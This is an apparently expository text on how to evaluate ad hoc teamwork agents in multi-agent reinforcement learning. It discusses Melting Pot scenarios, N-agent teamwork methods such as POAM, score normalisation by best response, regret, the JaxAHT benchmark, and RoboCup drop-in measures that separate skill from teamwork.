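*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of kitchens called Collaborative Cooking. Some have two cooks, and the candidate controls only one of them. Neither resident nor visitor mode strictly applies to these kitchens, but the candidate is in a visitor's position because it has no copies of itself to work with. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it has to walk round in the same direction as its partner, so an agent that learned the opposite direction in self-play would keep bumping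 into the other cook.

The larger kitchens are all in resident mode. In one, nine cooks share a room divided by a counter, with a gap that lets through one cook at a time. The candidate controls eight of them. The ninth carries everything through the gap by itself and relies on the others to move out of its way, so the eight do best if they pass plates and tomatoes over the counter and leave the gap free. A team that routinely uses the gap might work perfectly in self-play but jam when it has to work with one unfamiliar cook.

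The first agent can't adapt to someone else's way of working, while the second team's own way of working breaks down too easily. A good resident score is also weaker evidence of adaptation. For example, in another version of the nine-cook kitchen, the stranger stands still and the other eight can cook without it.

The contrast is sharper in an apple-harvesting game, where seven players share a map with a room full of apples. The room has two entrances, so it takes two players to defend. In the visitor scenario, one controlled agent joins six partners that know how to guard an entrance and harvest sustainably. Agapiou and colleagues note that this requires ad hoc teamwork. In the resident scenario, two of the five controlled agents start inside the room. They only need to cooperate with each other, and they score better if they keep the strangers out. A candidate can therefore get a high resident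 score by excluding strangers instead of working with them.

The published cooking scores are weak evidence of how common these failures are. In the 2021 experiments, no agent learned to cook better than one that moved at random. The 2022 agents also scored very low, because they trained without the extra rewards that usually help agents learn the first steps of a recipe.

Melting Pot also has a test in which copies of a single policy fill every seat. This test can show when policies depend on dividing the work among themselves. In a game about running chemical reactions, one learning method did well when its differently trained policies played together, but poorly when one policy filled all the seats, because some of the policies had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

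### Experiments with a changing number of controlled agents

Wang and colleagues tested five tasks in which all teammates share the same reward. In one, three predators chase a prey and score when at least two touch it at once. The other four are battles from the game StarCraft II: five marines against six, eight against nine, ten against eleven, and three Stalkers against five Zealots. The researchers left out several other tasks because teams from different training runs already worked well together in them, so the results apply to tasks where conventions matter.

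The partners came from five standard algorithms (VDN, QMIX, IQL, IPPO and MAPPO), each of which trains a whole team together. In each training game, the researchers drew $N$ from 1 to $M-1$ with equal probability and filled the other seats from one of these teams. The partners in a game had therefore trained together, unlike the ten separate partners in the seating count above.

Mixing two such teams can lower the score. In the battle of five marines against six, VDN teams averaged 17.2 points and MAPPO teams 18.8, but mixtures of the two averaged 8.8. A score may therefore also rise as $N$ approaches $M$ because the team becomes less mixed.

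The candidate, POAM, uses one neural network to run all the controlled agents. The network turns what each agent has seen so far into a short numerical summary of its teammates. During training, a second network has to predict the teammates' observations and actions from this summary, which forces useful information into it. The researchers compared POAM with three alternatives:

- the best of the five standard algorithms, trained in self-play
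- IPPO-NAHT, which is POAM without the summary of teammates
- POAM-AHT, which is POAM trained only with $N = 1$ and then copied into as many seats as necessary

"N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork" reports results from five training runs per method. Each final score is the average return over 128 games at each $N$ from 1 to $M-1$. POAM scored higher than the other methods on the tasks with three predators, three Stalkers and five marines. On the tasks with eight and ten marines, IPPO-NAHT eventually did about as well.

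These main results come from tests with the same partner teams used in training. The researchers then tested POAM and IPPO-NAHT with teams from new runs of the five algorithms. Both scored lower with these new teams. POAM kept a clear lead in the same three tasks and a smaller one in the other two.

POAM and POAM-AHT did about equally well at $N = 1$. POAM did better at every larger $N$, while POAM-AHT got worse as the number of its copies increased. Training with a changing $N$ therefore helped only in games where the agent also had to work with its copies, and didn't make a lone agent better at joining a team of strangers.

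### What an equal average over $N$ hides

Giving every $N$ the same weight makes the traditional ad hoc teamwork setting, $N = 1$, count for less as teams grow. It makes up half the games for a team of three and a ninth for a team of ten.

The paper's results fit this pattern. The table compares POAM-AHT, the agent trained for one seat, with QMIX, which had the highest average of the five standard algorithms in every task. Each number is an average over partners from the other algorithms.

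| Task | Team size | Share of games with $N=1$ | POAM-AHT | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 3 | 1/2 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Stalkers | 3 | 1/2 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| Five marines | 5 | 1/4 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Eight marines | 8 | 1/7 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| Ten marines | 10 | 1/9 | 15.9 | 18.3 |

The one-seat agent wins easily in the small teams and loses in the large ones. The changing weight of $N = 1$ is probably only part of the cause. Teams from different algorithms also mixed much better in the ten-marine battle than in most other tasks, which helped QMIX, though POAM-AHT had trained with partners of these kinds and QMIX only with itself. Copying clearly hurts the one-seat agent. A full team of ten copies averaged 12.2 points, while teams that the standard algorithms had trained together averaged between 18.9 and 19.9.

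The equal average also doesn't distinguish the candidate from its partners. Suppose an evaluator mixes agents from teams A and B in every proportion. Three As with two Bs is the same line-up whether A or B is the candidate, so averaged over all $N$ from 1 to $M-1$, both get the same score, apart from differences in who sits where. The paper's cross-play tables accordingly list one number for each pair of algorithms, which measures how well A and B work together overall. Separate scores for each $N$ would also show whether A works well with Bs when it controls only a few seats and when it controls most of them.

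### Shapley Machine and Centralized Critics

Two later lines of work keep this general test and change the training method. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a shared reward doesn't identify which agent earned it. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. Under this rule, the shares add up to the total, members who contribute equally get equal shares, and each member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

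The method builds these properties into its estimates of each agent's worth, which guide its learning. The test still measures the team's return and does not use these properties to score agents.

The researchers used the same five tasks and five kinds of partner, drew a new number of uncontrolled agents for each game, and compared their method, Shapley Machine, only with POAM. Over five training runs, Shapley Machine did better than POAM with the predators, the Stalkers and the five marines, and about as well with eight and ten marines. In the two largest teams, training was unstable until they limited how fast the estimates could change. In the theory, one setting of the algorithm depends on the number of groups a team could form. That number roughly doubles with each extra member, so for the largest teams the researchers used the length of a game instead.

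Their 2026 follow-up, which drew the distinction between internal cooperation and external teamwork, tested two kinds of unfamiliar partner. When the partners came from new runs of familiar algorithms, the full method beat POAM in every task except the ten-marine battle. When they came from algorithms the agents had not encountered, a version without the rule that shares must add up to the total did as well or better in most tasks.

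Wang and colleagues attributed their wide confidence intervals to averaging over different numbers of controlled agents. This is a good reason to calculate a separate interval for each $N$, as they do in their appendix. A steady difference between $N = 1$ and $N = 4$ is a finding about the candidate and shouldn't count as random error.

In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of critic, the part of a learning algorithm that estimates how well a game is going. One kind received only the controlled agents' observations and actions, and the other also received the partners'. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the agents won't have in the test.

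They began with a game in which two controlled agents and four partners each choose 0 or 1 and get a point if all six match. The partners lean towards 0 in some games and towards 1 in others. Giving the critic this leaning helps it separate the effect of the agents' choices from luck in which partners they were given. In the case they worked out, this reduced the variance of the learning signal from 0.221 to 0.124. They also give an example where the information increases the variance.

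The wider experiments used POAM and MAT, a method that controls all of the candidate's agents with a single model. In a hunting game where two agents must act together to catch a stag, the better-informed critic raised MAT's score with all four kinds of partner, by 0.20 to 0.50 points, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. In the battle of eight marines against nine, it raised POAM's score by 0.54 to 1.00 points with each of five kinds of partner, all significant, but made no significant difference for MAT. The tests compared every pairing of a training run with a partner team. Many of those pairings share a run, so the reported significance somewhat overstates the evidence.

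### What the controlled agents may share

The better-informed critic gives a candidate no special advantage in the test itself, because the agents play without it. What the controlled agents can share during play is another matter. The game that a team wins if exactly one of three agents chooses 1 shows how much the rules can be worth. Suppose the candidate has two of the three seats, at random, and the team plays one round:

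| What the two controlled agents know | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing that tells them apart | 4/9 |
| Their own seat numbers | 5/9 |
| Their seat numbers and which seats the candidate has | 6/9 |
| Everything, through a shared controller | 6/9 |

In the second row, the best rule is to choose 1 in seat 1 and 0 in the other two. This divides the job correctly unless the candidate controls seats 2 and 3, because both copies then choose 0. The copies can avoid this if they know which seats the candidate controls. The chance of winning rises by half from the first row to the third, although the agents have become no better at dealing with their partner.

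Published tests set different rules for the controlled seats. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the controlled agents can't communicate, but the network they share receives each agent's ID number and can make them behave differently. Melting Pot draws the policy for each controlled seat independently, so a designer can't assign jobs in advance, and the same policy may fill more than one seat. If the suite fills eight seats from nine trained agents, the chance that all eight are different is below 1%.

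*Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a 2025 paper, comes closest to treating the controlled agents as a single decision-maker. Its model, MAT, takes in the observations of all the controlled agents and chooses their actions one after another, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. In a battle where each soldier sees only its surroundings, a model controlling five soldiers would use all five views to choose their actions, while each partner would have only its own view.

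The example that McAlinden and colleagues analyse also depends on such a link. Its two controlled agents both choose 0 with probability 0.8 and both choose 1 with probability 0.2. Two agents choosing independently with the same probabilities would disagree 32% of the time. However, the best policy in that game is always to choose 0, which agents can do without a link.

Whether a link is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company's robots will be able to exchange data at work, the link belongs in the test. It is less relevant to how well an agent works with strangers, because it mostly helps the copies work with each other. If the candidate can run without the link, an evaluator can play the same seatings with it on and off and report both scores.

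### Comparing a one-seat candidate with a team

A designer may have built one candidate to control a single seat and another to control several. They can be compared directly at $N = 1$, where each fills the same seat with the same partners. The multi-seat candidate has usually had less practice at $N = 1$. If it trained in a team of ten with $N$ drawn uniformly from 1 to 9, only a ninth of its games had $N = 1$, so matching the single-seat candidate is a good result.

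At larger $N$, the evaluator must fill the extra seats with copies of the one-seat candidate, as in the POAM-AHT comparison. This is fair for a buyer who needs five robots and has to choose between the two products, but it is an unfair test of the one-seat design because that agent wasn't built to work with copies of itself.

The evaluator should also control which partners leave as $N$ grows, because replacing a weak partner with a copy of the candidate raises the score more than replacing a strong one. One solution is to replace partners in a fixed order, so that the test with two controlled agents replaces the same partner as the test with one, plus one more. The difference $J_2 - J_1$ then comes from a single replacement, which is the same for both candidates. Repeating the test with other orders keeps the result from depending on which partner left first.

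It also helps to run the partners' original team ($N = 0$) as a baseline. Suppose this team earns 18 points, and a candidate earns 10 at $N = 1$ and 17 at $N = 4$ in a team of five. The team scored 8 points lower when the candidate took one seat, and the candidate's high score at $N = 4$ came with only one unfamiliar partner.

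## Adjusting scores for weak and strong partners

How much a team can score depends on the candidate's partners as well as the candidate. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated the highest return that any teammate could achieve with each of nine partners in Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen. The estimate was 285.9 points with the strongest partner and 96.9 with a hand-coded partner that only handles onions. A score of 90 is therefore poor with the strongest partner but very good with the onion-only one.

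A plain average over these partners also gives the strong ones more influence. A candidate that improves from half the maximum score possible with each partner to the full maximum gains 143 points with the strongest partner but only 48 with the onion cook.

### Dividing by the best response

The usual remedy is to divide the candidate's return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, proposed this measure under the name BR-Prox, and *JaxAHT* calls it the best-response-normalised return. If $B(P_k)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can earn with the partners $P_k$, the average over $K$ sets of partners is

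$$S_{\text{norm}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{J(\pi, P_k)}{B(P_k)}.$$

A score of 1 means that nobody could have done better with these partners. Here is an invented example in which normalising changes the winner:

| | Strong partner | Weak partner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 200 | 40 | |
| Candidate U, raw return | 180 | 10 | 95 |
| Candidate V, raw return | 150 | 36 | 93 |
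| Candidate U, normalised | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| Candidate V, normalised | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 |

U scores 30 points more than V with the strong partner and 26 fewer with the weak one, so U wins on raw returns. Normalising makes a point earned with the weak partner count five times as much as one earned with the strong partner, and V then wins easily.

Wang and colleagues argue in the *ROTATE* paper that normalising is necessary because ad hoc teamwork is about being a good partner for a given teammate. That is a good reason to prefer V here, but someone who earns money from each soup and expects to meet both partners equally often should still choose U. In the *ROTATE* experiments, the same method came first in each of the six tasks with or without normalising.

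Normalising can also reveal weaknesses that raw returns hide. When Wang and colleagues split the ZSC-Eval partners into stronger and weaker halves, the candidates scored lower relative to the best response when paired with the stronger partners. Raw averages might have shown the opposite, because teams with strong partners can get higher returns.

Even the best candidate may be unable to score 1 with every partner. The *ROTATE* paper gives an example in which two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. Each partner has a best response that always succeeds, but a candidate that doesn't know which partner it has can average only ½.

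A candidate takes time to learn about its partner, so it can learn more in longer games. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the best responses to many partners, then tested it in series of games with new ones. The model started each series with no record of the partner's behaviour. A best response doesn't need to learn who its partner is, so it helps to report the early and late games of such a series separately.

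### Estimating the best response

Apart from some foraging partners with a known maximum, exact best responses are too hard to compute, so *JaxAHT* estimates their returns in three steps:

1. Train a new agent from scratch with each partner in the test, for 10 million steps.
2. Test every partner with every one of these agents.
3. For each partner, take the highest average return.

If $\beta_j$ is the agent trained with partner $j$, the estimate for partner $k$ is

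$$\hat{B}(P_k) = \max_j J(\beta_j, P_k).$$

The second step is useful because an agent trained with one partner sometimes does better with another than the agent trained for the job.

Even with this check, the estimates were sometimes too low. Several candidates in the benchmark earned more with a partner than any agent trained as a best response to that partner. The researchers think the candidates did better because they had practised with varied partners and could carry over what they learned. An agent that starts from scratch with one difficult partner may rarely see a success to learn from.

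Underestimating the best response's return inflates the score. Suppose the true best response earns 125 points, but the best trained agent, which serves as the estimate, earns only 100. A candidate that averages 90 then scores 0.90 instead of 0.72, and one that averages 110 scores 1.10. The error is probably larger for partners that are hard to learn with, which gives those partners too much weight in the average. This can change the ranking of the candidates, whereas an error of the same percentage for every partner would not.

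Both *JaxAHT* and the *ROTATE* experiments therefore raise the estimate whenever a candidate exceeds it. In the example, the estimate rises to 110, and the other candidate's score drops from 0.90 to 0.82 even though it has played no more games. So normalised scores from two publications are comparable only if both used the same estimates. Wang and colleagues publish their estimate for each partner and the raw average for each task.

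Taking the highest measured return can also make the estimate too high. If ten agents all have a true average return of 100 points and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the highest measurement will be about 108 on average. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of games to choose the best agent and a new set to measure its return.

Errors in the best-response score can be large for individual partners even when the average error is small. The *ROTATE* method trains a best response alongside each partner it creates. For five partners in another kitchen, Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues also trained new best responses with twice as much practice. The average difference was only 0.9 points, but the individual differences ranged from 23.4 points in favour of the new agents to 29.1 against them. With the partner that showed the 29.1-point difference, the original best response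 earned 178.4 points and the new ones averaged 149.3. A candidate that averaged 120 points with this partner would score 0.67 relative to the original best response and 0.80 relative to the new ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their original estimates were not systematically too low. But all the agents in the comparison learned by the same basic method, so they could all have missed the same better strategy.

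The estimate also has to match the candidate's seat and partners. When seats are unequal, the evaluator needs a best response for the candidate's seat. In larger teams, the evaluator needs a separate one for every set of partners, as the ZSC-Eval formula specifies. With five seats and a pool of ten partners, that means 210 best responses.

### Where ratios fail

Dividing by the best response's return works poorly when that return is close to zero. If the best possible teammate averages 4 points with a nearly useless partner, two candidates whose returns differ by 2 points get scores that differ by 0.5. If the best possible teammate averages 200 points, the same 2-point difference changes the scores by only 0.01. If no teammate can earn anything with a partner, the score is 0 divided by 0, and the evaluator has to leave that partner out.

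A ratio can reverse the ranking when returns are negative. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studies robots that sometimes compete for the same destination. Each robot queries its own copy of a language model about which robot should get it. The payoff is minus the number of steps until the last robot arrives, with an added penalty if the answers conflict.

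In one example with two robots, the payoff is −5 if both choose the second robot and −8 if both choose the first. It is −10 if each claims the destination and −11 if each leaves it to the other. Dividing by the best payoff, −5, gives scores of 1, 1.6, 2 and 2.2, so the worst outcome gets the highest score.

Sinishaw and colleagues avoid this by placing each payoff $u$ between the best outcome $O$, the worst outcome $W$ and a reference $N$:

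$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u-N}{O-N} & \text{if } u \geq N \\[2ex] \dfrac{u-N}{N-W} & \text{if } u < N \end{cases}$$

The reference is the lowest payoff at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no robot can improve the payoff by changing only its own strategy. In the example, $N = -8.75$ and the four scores are 1, 0.20, −0.56 and −1.

This scale has drawbacks too. It is undefined when the reference equals the best outcome, and Sinishaw and colleagues leave those conflicts out of their averages. A step of travel also counts differently above and below the reference (0.27 above and 0.44 below in the example).

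A simpler solution is to subtract a lower reference $L(P)$ from both returns before dividing, as the RecBayes score does with a random agent's result:

$$\frac{J(\pi,P)-L(P)}{B(P)-L(P)}$$

*JaxAHT* and the *ROTATE* experiments in effect set $L$ to zero. This is reasonable when the worst a bad teammate can do is reduce the team's return to zero, but not in kitchens where the team loses points for wrong dishes.

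Zero is also too low a reference when the partner can do most of the task alone. With the most capable cooks in Jing and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a plain ratio would give a random agent and the trained models similar scores. Setting $L$ to the random agent's return would subtract the points the cooks earn without useful help, but the remaining range might be very small.

### Regret and reference agents

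An evaluator can also subtract without dividing. Wang and colleagues define *cooperative regret* as the return of the best response minus the candidate's return:

$$CR(\pi, P) = B(P) - J(\pi, P)$$

Candidate U has a regret of 20 points with the strong partner and 30 with the weak one, for an average of 25. V has regrets of 50 and 4, for an average of 27. U is therefore ahead by 2 points, the same margin as with raw returns. The two margins always match because the best response's return doesn't depend on the candidate. Average regret measures how much a candidate could still improve, but it doesn't stop strong partners from dominating the average.

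Regret works with zero and negative returns, but it needs the same estimate of the best response as the ratio. Estimated regret can therefore be negative, even though true regret can't. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, *ROTATE*'s regret estimates stayed below zero from about the eighth round of training. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the candidate's growing skill and partly to too little training time for the new partners and their best responses.

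Two other baselines avoid the need to find a best response:

| What the evaluator subtracts | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the member who was replaced | The original team has usually played already | A weak member is easy to beat, and a strong one may share conventions with the team |
| Return with a fixed reference agent | Every laboratory can run the same agent | The agent may suit some partners by chance |

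Neither adjustment changes which candidate has the highest average, provided that all candidates face the same partners and vacancies. Both give the scores a meaningful zero, so a positive difference means that the team did better with the candidate than with the agent it replaced, or than with the reference agent.

When the partner is a model of human play, the *ROTATE* paper uses the replaced member as the baseline, but divides instead of subtracting. It divides each candidate's return with a human model by the return two copies of that model earned together. In five kitchens, the seven methods scored between 0.24 and 0.89, so every method did worse on average than a second copy of the human model. A score above 1 was possible even without estimation error, because a copy of the model isn't necessarily its best partner.

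### The JaxAHT benchmark

*JaxAHT* uses normalised returns to compare ten training methods on five tasks: foraging on a 7×7 and a 12×12 grid, two Overcooked kitchens (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring) and the reduced version of Hanabi. It leaves out two other kitchens because Wang and colleagues had found, using ZSC-Eval, that the usual methods scored about equally well in them.

Three of the ten methods train a candidate with an existing population of partners. PPO is a plain learning algorithm, while LIAM and MeLIBA add a model of the partner. The other seven methods also create the training partners. FCP, for example, saves agents at several stages of separate self-play runs, while ROTATE keeps creating partners with which the current candidate has high regret.

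To make the comparison fair, the developers gave every method in a group the same number of training steps. The methods that create partners had 195 million and the others had 30 million, with twice as many in Coordination Ring. For most methods, the developers first tried 140 combinations of settings on each task. They then ran each method five times with its best combination.

Tuning on this scale used to be impractical. The library can train 300 agents with LIAM on one graphics processor in about two hours, while the developers estimate that older software would need more than eight days. The settings mattered a great deal, so a new method that its inventors had tuned carefully could easily beat an older one they hadn't tuned.

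No method won on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. Some of the library's developers also developed ROTATE, but these results are less favorable to ROTATE than those in its own paper, where it beat both FCP and CoMeDi on all six tasks.

FCP's good result was surprising because its limitations had inspired several of the newer methods. An earlier *JaxAHT* abstract reported that preliminary runs reproduced the established ranking of methods. The developers suggest that earlier studies may have controlled training time less strictly than the final benchmark.

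The benefit of modelling partners depended on the task, as the MeLIBA results in Overcooked and Hanabi also show. LIAM beat the plain algorithm in Cramped Room, but all three methods performed about equally well in both foraging tasks. The developers suggest that the plain algorithm's memory may be enough to track a partner in tasks without distinct roles. An additional modelling goal could then interfere with learning to play well.

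This is only tentative evidence for partner modelling in role-based tasks, because both such tasks were Overcooked kitchens. Testing a role-based task from another game would show whether the roles themselves explain the result.

The methods that create their whole partner population before training a candidate also scored notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one. The methods that develop partners and candidate together had similar scores on the two grids, as did the three methods with ready-made partners. Results from small tasks may therefore overstate how well the first approach would do on larger ones.

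### The average partner or the worst one

An average of normalised scores can hide a partner with whom the candidate fails. In the *ROTATE* experiments, COLE and another method, PAIRED, both averaged 101.6 raw points in Coordination Ring. But PAIRED's lowest normalised score with any partner was 0.33, compared with 0.22 for COLE, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. That is a good reason to prefer PAIRED for someone who can't choose their teammate.

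A method with the highest average score can still do badly with one partner. ROTATE had the highest average in Cramped Room, but with its worst partner there it achieved only 34% of the estimated best return. In foraging, its lowest score was 0.79.

Which agent looks safer also depends on the measure. V's lowest normalised score is 0.75 and U's is 0.25, which favours V, but V's largest regret is 50 points and U's is 30, which favours U. Choosing the agent with the higher minimum normalised score helps avoid losing most of the little that a weak partner could achieve, while choosing the one with the lower maximum regret limits the largest loss in points.

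Raw returns are a poor basis for choosing the worst case. In a small game from the *ROTATE* paper, the team gets 5 points with one partner whatever the candidate does. With another partner, the team gets 1 point if the candidate chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A candidate that always chooses A has its lowest raw return with the second partner, even though it plays perfectly with both.

As with seats, the lowest of several measured scores tends to underestimate the true lowest score. It also depends heavily on which partners are in the pool. One very difficult partner can determine every candidate's lowest score, but adding that partner changes an average over 20 partners by at most 0.05 if normalised scores lie between 0 and 1.

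Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean in ZSC-Eval, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes the summary less sensitive to unusual results, but the discarded scores may include the failures that matter most.

Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 with six partners and 0 with two others, while a second candidate scores 0.7 with all eight:

| Summary | First candidate | Second candidate |
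|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.70 |

The interquartile mean is much higher for the first candidate because it excludes both failures. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but that range would be 0.9 to 0.9 here. Publishing the score with each partner, next to the estimated best return, would show the two failures.

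## Separating teamwork from individual skill

Adjusting a score for the partners still leaves the candidate's own ability in it, so a skilled agent can score well without cooperating.

MacAlpine and colleagues found a case like this when they replayed the three-dimensional simulation event of RoboCup 2013, in which ten entrants each supplied two simulated humanoid robots. Across 630 games, the entry from their own university, UT Austin Villa, averaged a goal difference of +0.78. They then tried a version that only dribbled and never kicked the ball, so it couldn't pass. It averaged +1.37, more than any entrant in the original replays.

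UT Austin Villa had won the league's world championship in 2011 and 2012, so its players were probably more skilled than most of their partners. A pass would often have given the ball to a robot that could do less with it. Keeping the ball was good for these teams, so the 2010 test would correctly rank the dribbling version higher with these partners. But the higher score doesn't mean that this version coordinates better, and it is a poor predictor of how the agent would do with equally skilled partners.

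### Drop-in and main-competition rankings

In RoboCup's main competition, each entrant fields a whole team of its own players. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, report that entrants who did well in that competition also tended to do well in the drop-in events. They suspect that individual skill was the main reason.

This would not be surprising, because an entrant's players usually walk, kick and find the ball with the same software in both events. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016) report in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* that seven of the 23 entrants that described their strategy for the 2015 real-robot event also used their normal match behaviour.

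The strength of the link between the two rankings varied, though. In the table, 1 means that both events ranked the entrants in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

| Drop-in event | Entrants compared | Rank correlation with full-team results |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, 2013 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Real robots, 2014 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Real robots, 2015 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 3D simulation, 2013 (replayed) | 10 | 0.70 |
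| 2D simulation, 2013 (replayed) | 9 | 0.13 |

The two simulation figures come from rankings published by MacAlpine and colleagues, who replayed the drop-in events and also had most entrants' full teams play UT Austin Villa's full team many times. Luck has little influence on these rankings. The real-robot entrants, however, played at most eight drop-in games each, and random results in so few games tend to hide a correlation.

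A single entrant, WrightEagle, explains most of the low figure for the 2D event. Its full team won the main competition and beat UT Austin Villa by an average of 6.5 goals, but it came last in the drop-in replays with an average of −6.2. Without WrightEagle, the correlation rises to 0.62. Skill usually helped entrants in both events, but it didn't guarantee that their players could work with strangers.

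### Expected and actual goal difference

MacAlpine and Stone isolate teamwork by predicting how an agent's mixed teams would do if only skill mattered, then subtracting this prediction from the teams' actual results. They estimate skill from games between uniform teams, in which all the players on a side are copies of one agent.

Let $r(a,b)$ be the average goal difference when a uniform team of agent $a$ plays a uniform team of agent $b$. If $a$'s team usually wins by two goals, $r(a,b)=2$ and $r(b,a)=-2$. For a game between two mixed teams $A$ and $B$, each with players from $K$ entrants, the predicted goal difference is the average over all pairs of opponents:

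$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} r(a,b)$$

Averaging this prediction over every possible game that includes agent $a$ eliminates most of the terms. If $c$ and $d$ are two other agents, $c$ is $a$'s teammate and $d$ is an opponent in some games, and their roles are swapped in equally many others. Since $r(c,d)=-r(d,c)$, the contributions from these games cancel.

Only the terms that include $a$ remain. If there are $N$ entrants, each of the other $N-1$ is $a$'s opponent in a fraction $K/(N-1)$ of its games. Multiplying this by $1/K^2$ gives the expected goal difference due to $a$'s skill:

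$$\text{skill}(a)=\frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{b\neq a} r(a,b)$$

The teamwork value is what remains after subtracting it from the average goal difference in actual mixed games:

$$\text{teamwork}(a)=\text{actual}(a)-\text{skill}(a)$$

MacAlpine and Stone first applied these formulas to simulated robots that differed only in their top walking speed. Agent100 could walk at full speed, Agent90 at 90% of it, and so on down to Agent60. Over 100 games against each opponent, uniform teams of Agent100 beat Agent60 by an average of 1.73 goals, Agent70 by 1.36, Agent80 by 0.78 and Agent90 by 0.24.

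The mixed games had ten entrants, two at each speed, with five entrants per side. Each of the four results therefore counts twice, and the expected difference between Agent100 and the other full-speed entrant is zero:

$$\text{skill}(\text{Agent100})=\frac{2(1.73+1.36+0.78+0.24)}{5\times 9}=\frac{8.22}{45}\approx 0.183$$

This is much smaller than the margins between uniform teams because Agent100 is only one of five entrants on its side.

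### A test with deliberately poor teammates

To check the measure, MacAlpine and Stone made agents whose teamwork they already knew, with two versions at each speed. The normal version went to the ball only if it was the closest player on its team, and otherwise waited two metres behind the ball in support. The poor teammate went to the ball even if an unfamiliar partner was closer or already there, so it got in its partner's way. With copies of itself, it behaved exactly like the normal version.

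Ten entrants can form two teams of five in 126 ways. The researchers played each line-up ten times, for a total of 1,260 games, with these results:

| Walking speed | Expected from skill | Actual, normal | Actual, poor teammate | Teamwork, normal | Teamwork, poor teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.204 | 0.109 | 0.021 | −0.074 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.123 | −0.018 | 0.013 | −0.128 |
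| 80% | 0.000 | 0.087 | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| 70% | −0.118 | 0.017 | −0.169 | 0.135 | −0.051 |
| 60% | −0.174 | −0.055 | −0.196 | 0.119 | −0.022 |

The full-speed poor teammate ranked third of the ten agents by actual goal difference, ahead of three normal agents. Subtracting the expected goal difference from the actual one put all five normal agents above all five poor teammates. If the teamwork values were noise, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252.

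Some individual comparisons are close. The lowest-ranked normal agent is 0.035 goals ahead of the highest-ranked poor one. In the 2013 replays of the same league, 630 games gave a standard error of about 0.065 goals, which suggests roughly 0.046 for 1,260 games. A second run could easily have reversed their order.

The evidence is stronger when both agents have the same speed. The normal version did better at every speed, by an average of 0.15 goals. But the new measure is unnecessary for these comparisons, because both versions have the same expected result, which cancels out. The measure is useful only for comparing agents of different skill.

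### The advantage for weak agents

The teamwork values in the table may be flawed, because the two slowest normal agents have the highest values even though they cooperate in exactly the same way as the faster ones.

The problem grew when MacAlpine and Stone included agents as slow as 40% of full speed. The slowest, Agent40, had an average goal difference of −0.270 in mixed games, while its uniform-team results predicted −0.710. The gap of 0.440 was its teamwork value, by far the highest of any agent. A poor teammate at 50% speed had a teamwork value of −0.004, higher than those of normal agents at 70%, 85% and 90%.

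A likely cause is the assumption that every entrant's skill counts equally. A team made up entirely of very slow robots loses heavily because none of them reaches the ball in time. In a mixed team, faster partners reach the ball first, so a slow robot hurts the team less than the formula predicts.

MacAlpine and Stone correct for this with reference agents that have the same teamwork but different levels of skill. They give each reference agent an offset that brings its teamwork value to zero. For Agent40, the offset is −0.440. They plot the offsets against skill, draw a curve through the points and read off the offset for any other agent. An agent that scores zero after the correction cooperates about as well as a reference agent of the same skill.

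With five normal agents as references, the correction worked well. The two remaining normal agents scored 0.020 and −0.024, while the three poor teammates scored between −0.125 and −0.196.

However, the result depends on the shape of the curve. MacAlpine and Stone use a polynomial that passes through every reference point, which can swing well above or below neighbouring points. This happened when they applied the method to the ten entrants in the 2015 3D simulation event whose programs were available. They added five reference agents, played 1,000 games and used a statistical model to predict the rest.

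One entrant, HfutEngine3D, lay between two reference agents with offsets of −0.149 and −1.019. The curve dips between them and gave it an offset of −1.100, which is lower than either. Joining the reference points with straight lines instead would give it about −0.77. These choices have a large effect on its rank:

| Correction | HfutEngine3D's teamwork value | Rank among the ten entrants |
|---|---|---|
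| None | 0.65 | 1st |
| Straight lines between reference agents | −0.12 | 5th |
| Published curve | −0.45 | 8th |

More reference agents with skill close to HfutEngine3D's would settle the question better than a different curve.

UT Austin Villa came first after the correction, with a value of 0.375. MacAlpine and Stone note that the team's agent deliberately avoids running into teammates, while most entrants with low uncorrected values got in their teammates' way. This supports the measure, although the same laboratory built the winning entry, the reference agents and the measure.

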